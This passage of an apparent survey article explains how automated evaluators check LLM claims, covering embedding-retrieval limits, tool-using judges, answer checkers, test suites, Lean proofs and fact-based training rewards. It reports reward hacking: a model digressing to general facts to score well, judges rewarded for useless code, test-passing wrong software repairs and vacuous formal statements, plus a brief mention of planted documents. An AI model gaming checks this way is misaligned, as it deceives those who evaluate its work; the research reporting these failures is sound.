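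Keyword search and embedding search each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Keyword search is good at exact names and order numbers but misses synonyms. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, using 46 short descriptions of what people like. When they replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3's embedding model fell by 38.9%.

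Finally, a slower model often reranks the best candidates. It reads the claim and a passage together, so it can detect that the delivery page isn't about returns. But it may well leave the old return page first, because that page addresses the right question. An evaluator that reads only the top passage will then find "14 days" and reject a correct claim.

### Why the right passage may not arrive

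Better ranking cannot help if the collection lacks the relevant passage. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory and checked samples of them. Of 1,000 random subjects that GPT-5-mini had written about, Wikipedia covered only 567. They searched other websites for the remaining 433 and found usable pages on 311, which left the evaluator without a source for the other 122.

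In other cases the passage is in the collection but ranks too low. Suppose the evaluator reads five passages and the shop has 200 product pages that each mention returning goods. The policy page could easily come sixth, and a reranker that receives only the first five can't move it up. Reading more passages reduces this risk, but it takes more computation and gives the judge more irrelevant text.

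Checking some claims requires two passages, only one of which resembles the claim. Suppose the chatbot writes that customers can return an ear thermometer within 30 days. The policy page allows returns within 30 days "except for class B items", and a separate page defines class B as "anything that touches the body". The search will probably find the policy page, which shares many words with the claim, but may miss the definition, which shares almost none. A judge that reads only the policy page may accept the claim, although the two pages together refute it.

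The evaluator has to search again for "class B" to find the definition. WebGPT could do this because it chose its own queries and could follow links. GopherCite sent the original question to Google once, so it could only use what that query returned. Repeated searching also needs a stopping rule, because the next page might always contain another exception.

### What a single vector cannot represent

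Weller and colleagues showed that some retrieval misses are unavoidable when each text has one vector of a fixed size. They asked whether, for every set of *k* documents in a collection of *n*, some query ranks exactly those *k* at the top. All vectors have length 1, and every document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ, where γ (gamma) is a margin for noise and rounding.

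The proof relies on a minimum distance between queries. Any two different sets of *k* documents each contain a document that the other lacks. The query for each set must score the document found only in that set at least 2γ above the one found only in the other. Because the document vectors have length 1, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart.

Now draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions (numbers per vector), a ball's volume grows with the *d*th power of its radius, so the large ball has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)<sup>*d*</sup> small ones. Each possible set needs its own ball, which gives the bound:

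$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d \quad \text{and so} \quad d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The expression on the far left is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. Weller and colleagues consider a margin of 0.1 roughly standard. At that margin, embeddings need at least 4 dimensions to be able to return each of the 4,950 possible pairs from 100 documents. For a million documents, they need at least 425 dimensions to return every possible set of 100, and 3,296 to return every set of 1,000. Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

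The argument depends on the margin. The first version of the paper used sign rank, a measure from linear algebra that requires relevant documents to score higher than irrelevant ones, but not by any particular amount. That proof was correct but gives a much weaker limit, because an older mathematical result implies that about 2*k* dimensions are enough without a margin, however many documents the collection contains. No real system could use the construction behind that result, because it needs unlimited numerical precision.

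In practice, vectors need far more dimensions than the bound suggests. Weller and colleagues ignored language and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that retrieved it. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the bound's 4. They fitted a curve to these results and estimated that 1,024 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 4 million documents. This is a rough guess, because the experiments stopped at 45 dimensions.

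The researchers also built a search test called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, with 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Exactly two people match each query. All matches come from a group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair within it. A smaller version contains only those 46 descriptions. The table gives the share of matching descriptions that each system found.

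| System | Method | Full test, top 100 results | Small test, top 2 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Several vectors per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | One vector, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embed | One vector, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embed | One vector, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 19.0% |

Training one embedding model on similar queries about other items barely helped, and its top 10 results still contained at most 2.8% of the matches. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received the 46 descriptions as ordinary text.

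LIMIT is less closely connected to the bound than it may appear. The directly adjusted vectors could represent all pairs of 46 documents with only 12 dimensions, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed the small test. Their low scores must therefore come largely from how they turn language into vectors.

The bound also reveals little about ordinary queries. It proves that some sets of documents cannot be retrieved, but not which ones, and people ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. It also assumes that the top *k* must be exactly right, whereas an evaluator that reads ten passages can usually still use a relevant one ranked third. Results on standard tests also differ greatly from those on LIMIT. Of six embedding models, Qwen3's scored highest on BEIR, a widely used group of search tests, and second lowest on LIMIT. The limit probably matters very little for a claim that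 one policy page can settle. It matters more for claims about unusual combinations, such as "only two of our products are both vegan and safe for infants".

### Outdated and conflicting documents

The search in the worked example correctly found two return pages that concern the claim. It could not identify the 30-day rule as the replacement for the 14-day one, because neither cosine similarity nor BM25 uses dates. The older page may even score higher if customers and staff still use its wording. In Jiang and colleagues' BoolQ test, old passages made a model more likely to give old answers, and an outdated return page could mislead a judge in the same way.

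The shop could delete the old page, but that page may be the correct evidence if a customer ordered while the 14-day rule was in force. It is safer to store each rule's start and end dates and remove the wrong versions before ranking. The evaluator must then work out which date the claim is about, and the chatbot's sentence doesn't give one. A web page's last-modified date is a poor substitute for a rule's stored dates, since correcting a spelling mistake can make an old rule look new.

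Sources can also conflict even when both are current. A drug's manufacturer may give one maximum dose and a health agency another. Counting the pages that support each figure is an unreliable way to choose between them, because ten websites may have copied the same mistake from one source. GopherCite did not try to filter out untrustworthy sources. Nakano and colleagues suggested training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that raters would not see only the quotes that favour one side.

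LLMpedia's evaluator instead uses publisher ratings set in advance. Saeed and Razniewski gave 133 websites scores of up to 100, and the evaluator reads full pages only from sites that score at least 60. Britannica has 100 and WebMD 72. Sites not on the list get 70 if their address ends in .edu, .gov or .org, and 35 otherwise. This excludes many poor pages, but anyone can register a .org address, and a good publisher can still print an outdated figure. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) points out that interested parties can also plant documents in a collection to influence the answers based on it.

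### When the documents are silent

LLMpedia's evaluator uses GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and gives it up to ten claims from an article, together with evidence about the article's subject. The judge may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that contradicts the claim. If the evidence doesn't mention the matter, the verdict must be "insufficient". The prompt gives the example of a claim that a school opened in 1920. A source that gives 1850 as the opening year refutes the claim, but if the source describes only the school's location and art classes, the verdict is "insufficient".

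The evaluator searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's wording can't bias the search towards pages that agree with it, as it might if each claim were used as a query. But a page about the subject may omit a fact that a search for the claim would have found.

The rule makes a large difference to the results. For the 567 GPT-5-mini subjects that Wikipedia covered, the judge found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% unsettled. If a lack of evidence had counted as refutation, the share marked false would have been nearly 32%. The effect is strongest for obscure subjects. GPT-5-mini began with one article, then wrote about the subjects that article mentioned, and so on. Wikipedia supported 94.0% of claims one step from the start and 56.0% six steps away, but the refuted share never exceeded 2%.

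Even with the rule and examples in its prompt, the judge sometimes marked claims as "refuted" when the evidence just didn't mention them. The software searches the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient". This changed 2.3% of the original "refuted" verdicts. A human annotator then reviewed 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind, and 30 based on other websites, 10 of each kind.

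| Judge's verdict | Annotator agreed, Wikipedia | Annotator agreed, other websites |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| Refuted | 81.8% | 70.0% |
| Insufficient | 93.9% | 90.0% |

The web sample is tiny, but "refuted" was the least reliable verdict in both samples. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to how hard it is to tell a contradiction from an omission.

They also conclude that GPT-5-mini doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence to check those claims against. The low refutation rate is weak support for this. If a model invents a minor award for a little-known chemist, probably no page will deny that she won it, and the claim will count as "insufficient" alongside true facts that nobody has written down. The 1.2% therefore covers only errors that a source contradicted. To estimate how many of the unsettled claims are false,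 someone would have to research a sample of them by hand, using archives or specialist sources that the evaluator did not search.

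## Tool outputs, from 2023

From 2023, researchers gave evaluators calculators, code interpreters and other programs, so that they could compute an answer instead of searching for a text that states it. A search can only find what somebody has written down. Probably no page says that 120 euros plus 19% tax comes to 142.80 euros, but a calculator can produce that total. The result can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong, and it answers only the question that the evaluator turned into a calculation.

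Researchers usually count search engines as tools too, but a search engine returns text that someone else wrote, so its output has the same weaknesses as any retrieved document.

### The first evaluators with tools

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had language models check and revise their own answers. For a factual question, the model sends queries to Google and reads up to 400 characters from the top page. For a maths problem, it writes a program, and an interpreter returns the result or an error message. The model then critiques its answer, writes a corrected version, and can repeat the cycle. On factual questions, it stops after three corrections, or earlier if the answer no longer changes.

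On one set of 500 factual questions, search raised ChatGPT's share of exact matches with the reference answer from 51.8% to 62.0%. The share reached only 55.2% when the model had to make up its own evidence instead of searching.

The interpreter made less difference. On GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, revision raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. The first answers were already programs, so arithmetic was probably not the main source of error. Revision also seems to have made some correct answers wrong, because accuracy reached 83.9% when the researchers let the model revise only the incorrect ones.

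Later that year, *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Themis, a reward model that can use tools. Themis first writes whether it needs a tool. It then writes the call, receives the result, explains what the result means for the answer, and gives a numerical score. The researchers trained it on about 13,600 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. GPT-4 wrote many of the bad answers and planned the example tool calls.

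The table compares how often Themis and a reward model without tools, both built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, scored the good answer higher than the bad one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Tool that the questions call for | Without tools | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.67% | 90.91% |
| Weather service | 83.54% | 100.00% |
| Calendar | 83.96% | 100.00% |
| Code interpreter | 88.36% | 99.47% |
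| Calculator | 94.16% | 98.05% |
| Wikipedia search | 92.61% | 93.31% |
| Google search | 72.39% | 64.92% |

Tools that return a definite result improved the scores, while Wikipedia search made little difference and Google search lowered them. Li and colleagues attribute the drop with Google search to training questions from overlapping sources, especially Reddit. The calculator added only four points because the reward model could already detect most wrong sums.

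These test questions came from the same process as the training data, which probably inflates Themis's scores. Findeis and colleagues later tried it on four other datasets, and it chose the better answer only 48.0% to 49.5% of the time. They say their own setup may partly explain these results. The Themis code tool also needs ready-made tests for each problem, which ordinary pairs of answers don't include.

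### One check, step by step

Suppose an evaluator has to check the shop chatbot's tax claim.

The evaluator first chooses a tool. A web search would be a poor choice for a claim that needs a calculation. Findeis and colleagues' judge chooses by answering set questions about the text, such as whether it contains arithmetic that needs checking.

Next, the evaluator writes the call by translating the sentence into a formula. In Python, the correct call is `120 * 1.19`. If the evaluator mistakenly writes `120 + 0.19`, the code still runs without an error but returns 120.19, and the evaluator would then reject a correct total.

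Python returns 142.79999999999998 even for the correct call, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. The evaluator has to round this result to the nearest cent before comparing it with 142.80, or it will again reject a correct claim.

After rounding, the two numbers agree and the verdict is "supported". The arithmetic is right, but the customer may still get a wrong price. If the product qualifies for a reduced rate of 7%, the correct total is 128.40 euros. The evaluator copied the 19% from the chatbot's answer, so the calculation used the same wrong rate. The total is also wrong if the 120 euros already include tax. The evaluator gets no error message in either case.

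A better evaluator would check both that 120 plus 19% is 142.80 and that the 19% rate applies to this product. The calculator can check the first claim, but the second requires a tax table or the shop's database. An evaluator that splits the answer into claims may miss the second one, because the chatbot never stated it outright.

### Where tools improved agreement

Findeis and colleagues tested tools for judging long factual texts, code and mathematics. In their system, a language model first selects the tools that suit the two answers being compared. The system can then check facts with a web search, or use a code interpreter to run code or check maths. A final step combines the results and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge picks instead.

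The largest gains were in programming, where the judges that had favoured GPT-4's wrong solutions over correct ones did much better once they could run code. With an elaborate prompt, agreement with the correct choice rose from 38% to 72%. Even the old GPT-3.5-Turbo went from 31% to 71%. These judges still chose wrongly in more than a quarter of cases. They didn't need a ready-made set of tests, because the interpreter could write tests for each solution.

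On long factual texts, web search mainly helped judges with plain prompts. Excluding ties, human annotators made the correct choice 76.83% of the time, slightly less often than the best judges with search.

The maths results were mixed. One test paired the official answers to 116 GSM8k problems with GPT-4o's wrong answers. Judges with tools scored only about 56%, and the elaborate prompt without tools did better than all of them. On 483 problems from another dataset, RewardMATH, tools raised the same prompt's score from 87.91% to 92.55% and a plain prompt's from 75.41% to 92.75%.

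The way the researchers selected the 116 problems may explain some of this. GPT-4o also powered the judges, so a judge could easily misread a problem as GPT-4o had before and write a program that calculates the same wrong answer. Two of the official answers were also wrong. Findeis and colleagues found them by comparing the problems with publicly reported errors in GSM8k, then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no more errors. On those two problems, the judges with tools consistently preferred GPT-4o's correct answers and were marked wrong for it.

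Tools can also make a good judge worse. On simple programming tasks, where judges based on GPT-4-type models already scored above 97%, code execution lowered agreement by up to nine points. The researchers suspect that running the code added noise.

On general chat and safety questions, agreement fell by less than two points. The drop was small mostly because the system handed 73.9% of these cases to the ordinary judge. The researchers examined 30 cases in which the system used a tool and still chose wrongly. In nine, it picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal. In 18 of the 30, the judge was also wrong without tools.

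Giving GPT-4o search and code execution without the steps that guide their use didn't noticeably improve agreement on any of four datasets. With the elaborate prompt, the model also often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

### Training judges to use tools

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3, and trained it to use the tool. Their judge, TIR-Judge, can write Python code, run it, read the output and continue reasoning, with up to three runs per verdict. During training it judged about 26,000 sets of answers for which the researchers already knew the better one. Its reward was:

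$$R = R_c \times \left(0.1 + 0.9 \times \mathbb{1}[R_t = 1 \text{ and } R_f = 1]\right)$$

*R<sub>c</sub>* is 1 if the judge picks the better answer and 0 if it doesn't. *R<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if all the judge's code runs without errors and it stays within the three-run limit. *R<sub>f</sub>* is 1 if the output follows the required format and, for safety and general chat questions, the judge doesn't use the tool. A correct verdict therefore scores 1 if *R<sub>t</sub>* and *R<sub>f</sub>* are both 1, and 0.1 otherwise. A wrong verdict scores 0.

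The table compares three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on tests where the judge chooses between two answers.

| Test | No tool | Tool added, no training | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (mostly reasoning) | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench (programming) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench (general) | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
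| RewardBench (general) | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |

Part of the gain comes from practice at judging rather than from the tool, so Xu and colleagues trained another version on the same data without code execution. It did worse than the version with code on reasoning and instructions but slightly better on chat and safety. Size can also make up for a missing tool. RRM-32B, a text-only judge with four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge, scored 75.3% on PPE Correctness and 76.3% on CodeJudgeBench, where it beat TIR-Judge.

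In one of the researchers' examples, code helped TIR-Judge choose correctly between two letters that had to be written in capitals and use the letter O at least 40 times. It ran a short program, which counted 58 Os in one letter and 60 in the other and found that the second letter was not all in capitals, so it chose the first. The original Qwen3-8B counted by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second letter on the basis that it had more.

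Running code doesn't help much with facts. In a test where judges pick the best of several answers, TIR-Judge, which runs code, scored 84.1% on maths, compared with 74.9% for the much larger Claude Opus 4. On factual questions it scored 64.8%, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4.

The reward also depends on whether the code runs, but not on whether it tests the right thing. A program that counts the wrong letter runs without errors, and a judge guessing between two answers will pick the better one half the time, so useless code can earn the full reward. Repeated training should make this less common, since relevant code leads to correct verdicts more often.

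Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to check long answers with three search tools, which cover Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical papers on PubMed. Its reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \times \lambda \times R_{\text{tool}}$$

*R*<sub>EM</sub> is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the sign term is 1 only when the verdict is correct. *R*<sub>tool</sub> is 1 if the judge chose a suitable tool, and the weight λ is 0.5. A correct verdict scores 1.5 with a suitable tool and 1 without one, and a wrong verdict scores 0.

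Hu and colleagues tried other versions of the formula. Without the tool reward, the judge stopped searching and guessed from memory, and its accuracy fell. When it could earn the tool reward even with a wrong verdict, it searched far too much. Doubling the weight to 1 made no significant difference as long as the tool reward still required a correct verdict.

On the researchers' own tests, OpenReward chose the better answer 91.33% of the time. RM-R1, a judge with no tools, reached 68.00% after they trained it further on the same data. But on two established outside tests, OpenReward averaged 78.54% and the text-only RRM-7B averaged 78.14%. This is a decent result for OpenReward, because RRM-7B had more than 15 times as much training data, but it doesn't show a large benefit from search. Hu and colleagues also found that the training data of some competing judges overlapped with one of the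 outside tests, which may have raised those judges' scores.

The 91.33% is hard to interpret because of how the researchers built their own data. A language model wrote a question about a document, then answered it once with the document and once without. The researchers labelled the first answer as better without checking the individual pairs. Some strong general models usually disagreed with these labels. On the medical questions, without tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the answer labelled better only 33% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36%, where guessing would give 50%. These models may have preferred fluent but false answers, or many labels may be wrong. OpenReward may also have learned to recognise answers that resemble a document it can find, which are not always true.

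### Checkers that compare final answers

Many evaluators for maths and science use a much simpler tool, a program that extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with an answer key. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of such checkers and other automatic rewards. They report that the comparison programs rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one.

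Researchers measure the two errors using precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. On maths, the survey gives a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58.

Suppose a checker marks 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct. With a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.90, it accepts 450 correct answers and about 5 wrong ones, and rejects 50 correct ones. With a recall of 0.35, it would reject 325 of the 500 correct answers.

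Most of these rejections come from differences in notation. A program that compares text treats "142.80", "142.8 euros" and "€142,80" as three different answers. In one audit in the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were in fact correct. Another audit tested four configurations of widely used maths checkers on answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, so a model's score can depend heavily on a setting that few readers will notice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that extraction also fails, because models don't always put the final answer where the program looks for it.

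Looser matching can accept wrong answers. One configuration in the same audit accepts answers that are off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more, so 10,001 passes for 10,000. Liu and colleagues note that a checker should reject even an equivalent formula if the task was to simplify an expression. For example, "6/8" has the correct value but doesn't answer a question that asks for the simplest form of 6/8.

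A language model can replace the comparison program, since it can recognise the same answer in different notations. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 500 maths problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used instead rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, though other models would give different figures.

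### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Suppose the shop asks a model to write a program that adds tax, and the tests cover three products, all taxed at 19%. A program that multiplies every price by 1.19 passes all three tests but overcharges customers for products taxed at 7%.

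Adding tests reveals many faulty programs that the original tests accept. According to a survey by Gupta and Joshi, one group expanded the tests of HumanEval, a popular set of programming tasks, 80-fold, and models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. For MBPP, another popular set, Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept 15.3% of samples that extended tests reject. They do not specify whether this is a share of all samples or only of the rejected ones.

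The 15.3% also overstates the problem, because inspection found that only about half of these programs were wrong. The extended tests had rejected the others by mistake. A test can reject a correct program if it requires something the task never mentioned, such as a particular order of results. Adding tests catches more wrong programs, but any new test can be faulty.

Larger software tasks have the same weakness. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair real software, and a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which an automated attacker looked for repairs that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. When language models wrote additional tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected even the official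 repair.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its type. Almost all the error rates come from fixed collections of answers, and they may be higher when a model in training learns which mistakes the checker misses.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the rules, and a persuasive style can't get an invalid proof accepted. But somebody first has to translate the problem from ordinary language, and Lean doesn't check whether the translation keeps the original meaning.

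Suppose a problem asks for a proof about all whole numbers above 0, but the translator mistakenly writes "below 0" in a system where whole numbers start at 0. No such numbers exist, so anything the statement says about them counts as true. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous. A model can prove it in one line, and Lean will rightly accept the proof.

Gupta and Joshi's survey reports an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by formal proof. Some were vacuous statements or loopholes that inflated models' scores, and others were unprovable statements that lowered them. The survey also describes a system that automatically translates a model's answers into formal language and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

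### When a tool fails silently

If a program crashes, the evaluator gets an error message and can try again or abstain. A silent failure is harder to handle because it looks like a normal result. For example, a weather service may return data for another city with the same name, or a test program that finds no tests to run may report zero failures.

Few studies seem to have tested silent failures directly. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues took questions that Themis had judged correctly and altered what the tool returned. One question asked about the weather in New York on a certain day, and the good answer and the weather service both gave "sunny". The researchers changed the service's result to "raining" and counted "sunny" as the wrong answer. Themis's accuracy fell only marginally, so it nearly always followed the altered results.

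Li and colleagues present this as a strength, because it shows that Themis bases its scores on the evidence. This reliance also means that a faulty weather service would reverse its verdicts. GPT-4o had the opposite weakness in the experiment with swapped reference answers, where it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference. But a model is unlikely to have learned the weather on a particular day, so Themis had little basis for rejecting the tool's output.

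Training against error messages doesn't remove mistakes that produce no error message. In TIR-Judge's count of code failures, syntax errors fell from 4.95% for the untrained model with the same tool to 1.20% after training, and there were no crashes while the trained model's code was running. TIR-Judge still chose the wrong answer in about a quarter of the pairs in PPE Correctness. Most of those wrong verdicts must have come with code that ran without errors, or with no code at all.

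Developers can catch some silent failures by giving a tool a problem with a known answer. A tax calculator should return 119 for a price of 100 with 19% tax, and a test suite should reject a deliberately broken program. These checks detect a faulty tool, but not a wrong input, such as a 19% rate when a different rate applies.

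## Checked facts as a training reward, from late 2023

In late 2023, researchers began using fact-checkers' scores as a reward to train models that write long answers. A fact-checker's mistakes don't change the model when it is only used for grading, but training on its scores shifts the model towards whatever scores well, including answers that nobody wanted. Much of the researchers' later work has gone into preventing such answers from scoring well.

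### Preference pairs from FActScore

FactTune, which Tian and colleagues presented in 2023, turns FActScore results into preference pairs. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the evaluator scores each by the share of its claims that a source supports. Of any two answers with different scores, the higher-scoring one is preferred, so ten answers give up to 45 pairs.

A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs. For a prompt *x* with a chosen answer *y<sub>c</sub>* and a rejected answer *y<sub>r</sub>*, it minimises this loss:

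$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that it gave it before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may move from its earlier version. Both fractions start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. It falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The formula doesn't include the gap between the two answers' scores, so a pair scored 60% and 59% counts as much as a pair scored 60% and 10%.

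Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, tried to get better pairs by building a better evaluator. They trained FENCE, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on public datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. A larger Llama model wrote a critique explaining each verdict and searched Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph for more documents about each claim. The researchers kept a critique or a new document only if the larger model's verdict matched the human label.

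They then tested the evaluator on ten datasets, measuring balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. The original Llama model averaged 66.4%. Training on the human labels raised this to 71.8%, adding critiques to 73.7%, and then also adding the new documents to 74.7%.

The extra sources added one point. Nearly half of that came from a single dataset, and accuracy fell on two others. The researchers added all three sources at once, so nobody can tell from this test which of them helped. Each test question came with its own document, so the result suggests that training on varied documents makes an evaluator slightly better at checking claims against a document it is given. It doesn't show that three sources settle more claims than one. Because of the filter, FENCE also had few training examples in which new sources disagreed with old ones.

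The evaluator made more difference when the researchers used it to train another model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote biographies in which 51.0% of the claims were correct. FactTune raised this to 58.5% with the original Llama model as the evaluator, and to 60.9% with FENCE checking claims against the three sources. Xie and colleagues' full method reached 65.4%.

The full method also edits the answers before pairing them. If FENCE rejects a claim, the system prompts the model to judge whether the claim is true, without giving it any documents. If the model outputs "unknown", the system deletes the claim, and otherwise it corrects it. It deletes these claims because earlier research found that training a model on facts barely covered in its earlier training can make it fabricate more. Correcting every error instead gave 64.4% on 100 test prompts, only one point below the full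 method. The test used the same three evidence sources as the training.

### A reward with three parts

FactTune and FENCE both train offline, meaning the model writes all its answers before preference training begins. As the model changes, it may make new mistakes that the old preference pairs don't cover. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Meta described an online method for long answers, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and an evaluator scores each one.

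They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts, with four answers to each. As in KnowRL, the training algorithm reinforces answers that score above the average for their prompt. VeriScore, which searches the web for evidence on each claim, counts the supported claims *F* and all claims *T*. The reward is:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the original model's}]$$

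An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term rewards precision. The researchers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also lowers the reward for making a single safe claim. One correct claim scores 0.50, where the plain proportion of correct claims would be 1. Ten correct claims score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98.

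The second term rewards detail. It depends only on supported claims, so adding false ones leaves it unchanged and lowers the first term. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. With a natural logarithm and λ at 0.01, ten supported claims add 0.024 and fifty add 0.039.

A model can still satisfy the reward's precision and detail terms by changing the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and instead gave many correct facts about immigration law. Precision and detail were both high, but the answer contained almost nothing about Wildes.

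The third term is meant to reduce the advantage of such answers. The original Llama model writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the new answer, and picks the better one. If the new answer wins, the reward rises by μ, which was 0.1 in the main experiments.

That bonus is so small that the digression could still score higher. If the digression contains 30 claims, all supported, its first term is 30/31, or 0.97. A direct answer about Wildes with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 8/11, or 0.73, and the bonus raises it only to 0.83. The bonus matters most when answers have similar precision, which may be common among four answers to the same prompt.

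The researchers tested each part of the reward on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward used in training | λ | μ | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
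| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result comes from the run that used only the precision and relevance terms, with the detail term's weight set to 0. The hallucination rate, here the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%.

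The researchers warn that rewarding precision alone can make answers much shorter. In their precision-only run, however, the average number of claims per answer fell only from 45.6 to 40.1, and the number of supported claims rose. The extra 1 in the denominator may partly explain this. Irrelevance was a larger problem, and rewarding detail made it worse, since adding general facts is an easy way to raise both precision and detail. With the relevance term in place, a small detail reward added about four supported claims per answer with little downside.

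An offline version of the training, using DPO, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. The researchers ranked the DPO pairs by precision alone, so the missing relevance term, rather than offline training, could explain much of the difference.

The 31.9% may include true claims, because VeriScore also treats a claim as unsupported when the search finds nothing about it. The researchers did not have people check the answers, which they say would have cost about $4 per answer. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, although with different language models inside it, so the trained model may partly have learned which claims VeriScore accepts. Some subjects remained difficult. In biographies, the supported share rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims still lacked support.

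Online training on this scale depends on fast checking. Four answers to each of 4,000 prompts make 16,000 answers to check. Checking them one after another would take 22 days at VeriScore's original two minutes per answer, but about 22 hours at the five seconds Meta's faster version takes. The faster version still needed expensive hardware. Eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did the checking on 32 H100 processors, as many as the researchers used to update the model being trained.

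### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, October 2025) proposed a simpler reward. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 0 if the retrieved text contradicts any claim in the answer, no matter how many, and 1 otherwise.

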